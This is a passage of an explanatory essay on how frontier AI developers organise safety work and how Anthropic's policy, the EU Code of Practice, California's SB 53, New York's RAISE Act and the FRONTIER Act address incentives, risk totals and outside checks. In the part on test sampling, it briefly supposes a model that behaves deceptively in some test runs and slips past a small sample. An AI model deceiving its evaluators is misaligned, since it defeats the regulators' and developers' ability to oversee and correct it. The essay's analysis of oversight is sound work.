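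Anthropic sets other conditions besides the extra approval it needs from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If it considers the industry's risk high and relies partly on marginal risk, it has to compare its safeguards with competitors', explain the benefits of continuing and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to acknowledge when its own models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total.

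A company may cite its ability to contribute to safety research and policy as a benefit. Amodei has long argued that a responsible company influences its competitors much more if it is at the frontier, and he repeated this in a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He pointed to costly decisions, such as Anthropic's strict biological safeguards, as evidence that the company doesn't simply use this argument to justify whatever is profitable. Even so, a company can use the argument to count its own commercial success as a public benefit. Several developers could each believe that the world is safer with them in the lead, but they can't all be right.

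Anthropic's policy contains the beginnings of a joint solution. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it promises to match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. In the example of the five developers, the second promise would keep Anthropic from being the only company without safeguards.

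Both promises depend on information about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. All five companies could be willing to pay for safeguards, and Anthropic could still fail to act because none of them had given the others enough evidence of what it was doing.

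## Laws and codes on incentives and company-level reporting

A government can require every large AI developer to take the same precaution, so none has to wait for evidence about its rivals. The European Union and California already have rules on how developers organise their safety work. New York's rules take effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar bill is before the US Congress. All four are more specific about who must report a risk than about what employees gain or lose by reporting it.

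### Who answers for a risk under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most advanced models. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes. The part on severe risks, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a company to assign four jobs.

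| Job | What it involves | Arrangement that counts as compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | The executives who run research or products, with managers under them |
| Support and monitoring | Helping with this work and checking it, including risk assessments | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
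| Assurance | Telling the board whether the whole system is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

This is close to the banks' three lines of defence, but it also spells out the board's role. Its main advantage is that the head of product, who wants the launch, is also responsible for the danger. The product managers and responsible-AI staff who each thought the other group had the power would at least know whom to ask.

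A company may divide the work differently if that suits its structure. The condition on the monitoring executive is the strictest part of the standard arrangement. Jared Kaplan, who was both Anthropic's chief science officer and its Responsible Scaling Officer, would not have met it if his scientific post included running research. Anthropic could, however, give the monitoring job to another executive.

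The Code also requires senior management to monitor whether these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power, but it sets no minimum for any of them.

### Staff incentives in the Code

Measure 8.3 requires companies to promote a "healthy risk culture" and ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to it. Incentives appear only in its list of examples of such a culture. One example is giving staff who assess and reduce risk enough independence, and the right incentives, to discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments.

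This example is the only passage in the Code that directly concerns team targets, and it is weak. A company could point to other examples on the list, such as leaders explaining the safety framework to staff, and still promote product managers for launching on time. The example also mentions only people who work on risk. The executives who own the risk fall under the general duty to be balanced, but the Code doesn't regulate their bonuses.

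Another example is an anonymous survey on whether staff are comfortable raising concerns. If a company has 2,000 employees and only its 20 safety reviewers are afraid to object, the survey will still show that 99% of staff are comfortable. A regulator would learn more from the reviewers' answers alone, or from the criteria the company uses to promote reviewers.

The list does include "negative evaluations" as a form of retaliation that a company should avoid. The Code therefore covers appraisals, but only for people who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

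### Adding up risk, one model at a time

A company that follows the Code must decide whether each systemic risk from a model is acceptable and whether the model's overall systemic risk is acceptable. It must explain its criteria in advance and leave a safety margin for mistakes in testing. The Code goes further than Anthropic's policy on Risk Reports, which doesn't specify how to combine separate threats.

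However, the calculation covers one model at a time, so every model could pass while the company's total risk was too high, as with the ten teams that each stayed within their limit. The Code lets a company write one report for several models when it can't explain one without the others, but it doesn't require a company-wide total.

Before putting a model on the market, the company must write a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the company has to justify its decision to proceed, describe how it made that decision, and list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months. It doesn't have to write a report for a model it uses only internally, but it must still assess risk throughout development.

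### Signatories and enforcement

By September 2026, 21 organisations had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act but has to demonstrate its compliance another way. Signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

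The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

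In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how the companies changed their risk assessment and safety practices afterwards (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The publicly known steps so far are requests for information, so nobody can yet tell how the AI Office would treat a company that had assigned all four jobs but rewarded its reviewers for speed.

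### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It applies mainly to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" and how it reviews risks before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. SB 53 doesn't assign duties to specific executives or regulate pay and promotion.

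SB 53 is stronger than the EU Code on internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. This could alert officials to a risky model well before its public launch. But the law doesn't require a combined assessment, so a company with five internal models could summarise five separate ones.

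These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. A developer may write more frankly if its competitors can't read them, but METR or a journalist can't compare them with other evidence. The office also receives the company's conclusions without the test results behind them.

SB 53 also strengthens protections for employees who report AI safety violations (California Legislature, 2025). The state's attorney general can pass their reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and must publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027. These protections do much more to ease the fear of dismissal than to address missed promotions.

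New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The amendments brought it closer to California's law, with the same revenue threshold and a similar duty to publish and follow a framework. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

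The main difference is the regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) says that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write detailed rules. The department also supervises banks, so its staff know the problem of a risk officer who lacks the power to refuse. Whether they will apply that experience to AI developers depends on rules they have not yet written.

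### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It was still with a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than the state laws in checking how a company organises its safety work. It would require a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether the developer had followed its own framework. The auditor would also have to assess the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff who carry out the framework. This is worth assessing because Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with powerful risk officers tended to be safer. The company could not make the auditor's fee depend on the result.

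Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a verifier licensed by the federal government. The verifier would judge whether the framework was good enough, which is harder than judging whether the company had followed it. It would examine internal use as well as public releases and report at least every six months. The government would receive each report at the same time as the company, so managers could not ask for changes to the finished version before the government saw it.

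The verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. It would therefore be safer listing every conceivable weakness than letting a minor one pass, much as a reviewer who fears blame makes false rejections. But the developer hires the verifier and might avoid one known to be strict, and nobody knows which pressure would be stronger.

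Mowshowitz, who had not yet read the whole bill, objects in *AI #179 Part 2* that it doesn't require developers to bring catastrophic risk below a set level. For the largest developers, the bill treats protection as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test counts harm to the public, as the one in Anthropic's policy does, but he is right that it contains no fixed limit.

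He also worries that the bill would permanently override state laws and leave enforcement to a federal official who might not be interested. The bill lets state attorneys general sue, but they must first opt in under regulations that the same official writes. If the official never wrote them, the states might be unable to act.

### The rules compared

| | Does it reach team incentives? | Must a company combine its risks? | Who outside can check? |
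|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (enforcement of the AI Act since August 2026) | Only as an example of a healthy risk culture | Across the risks of one model | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models |
| SB 53 (law since September 2025) | No, apart from protecting staff who report dangers | No, but it covers internal use | State officials, who receive summaries |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not directly, though new rules might | Broadly follows California's approach | A new office in the financial regulator |
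| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Indirectly, through audits of senior safety staff's authority | No single total, but verifiers look at the whole company | Yearly auditors and, for the largest developers, licensed verifiers |

The American rules could also miss dangerous models that were trained more efficiently, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both define a frontier model by the amount of computing used to train it. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it.

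### How far companies have to go

Stelling and colleagues provide a baseline from 2025, before any of these rules had been enforced. The typical company scored 20% on risk governance, the part of its framework that sets out who decides and who checks. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every point would have scored 75%. This gap was the widest of the four areas they assessed, and companies could close much of it without new research because at least one company had already written down each commitment.

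Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal audit, and most scored zero on having an executive risk officer. The EU Code's standard arrangement includes both, so it is aimed at real weaknesses. A higher score would still be limited evidence of improvement, because companies received credit for having a commitment regardless of its quality. A company could gain points by adding a paragraph about an audit team that has no influence.

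### Paperwork and judgement

Critics often object that such rules produce documents without making AI safer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls SB 53 a foundational but limited regime and questions whether disclosure is an adequate response to catastrophic risk. Frequent deadlines can also displace better work, as Anthropic found with its own three-month testing schedule. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both set three months as the default interval for reports on internal use.

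Both let a company propose another schedule. To limit duplication, SB 53 lets a system card serve as the transparency report it requires for a new model, and the EU Code lets companies refer to reports they have already filed. Jay Obernolte's office argues that the FRONTIER Act spares smaller innovators by covering only companies that spend heavily on AI. Reporting can also influence decisions. At Anthropic, people thought harder about weakening a safeguard because they would have to explain the change in the next report.

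More seriously, a company can satisfy these laws by promising less. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer breaks its own framework, so a developer that writes "we will pause training" takes a legal risk that it could avoid by writing "we may consider pausing". Stelling and colleagues found many hedged phrases like the latter, and noted that it is unclear what would violate them. SB 53 slightly discourages companies from weakening their commitments by making them publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The EU Code does more, because it requires measurable risk levels and a decision not to proceed when the risk is unacceptable.

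Companies also choose what a regulator sees. The EU Code counters this by requiring at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test. If a model behaved deceptively in 5% of its test runs, there would be a 77% chance that a sample of only five runs included no deception. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs enough experts to read them.

Critics doubt that the EU AI Office can check what companies report. In an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also describes, the signatories complain that the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The AI Office also had a version of the problem it was asking companies to fix. When the Code came out, the experts who had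 led the drafting of its safety chapter warned that urgent deadlines kept the office's staff so busy that "it is nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier.

Since November 2025, people who work for AI developers, including contractors and board members, have been able to report suspected violations anonymously to the AI Office (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A reviewer whose warning was dropped from a report could use this channel to disclose the omission.

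A reviewer who thought the company was too cautious would have less to report. The EU Code encourages safeguards that preserve useful abilities, such as help with medical research, but neither it nor SB 53 requires companies to disclose the projects their reviewers block. Regulators are mainly responsible for protecting the public from false approvals, so it is understandable that the rules leave companies to find false rejections on their own.
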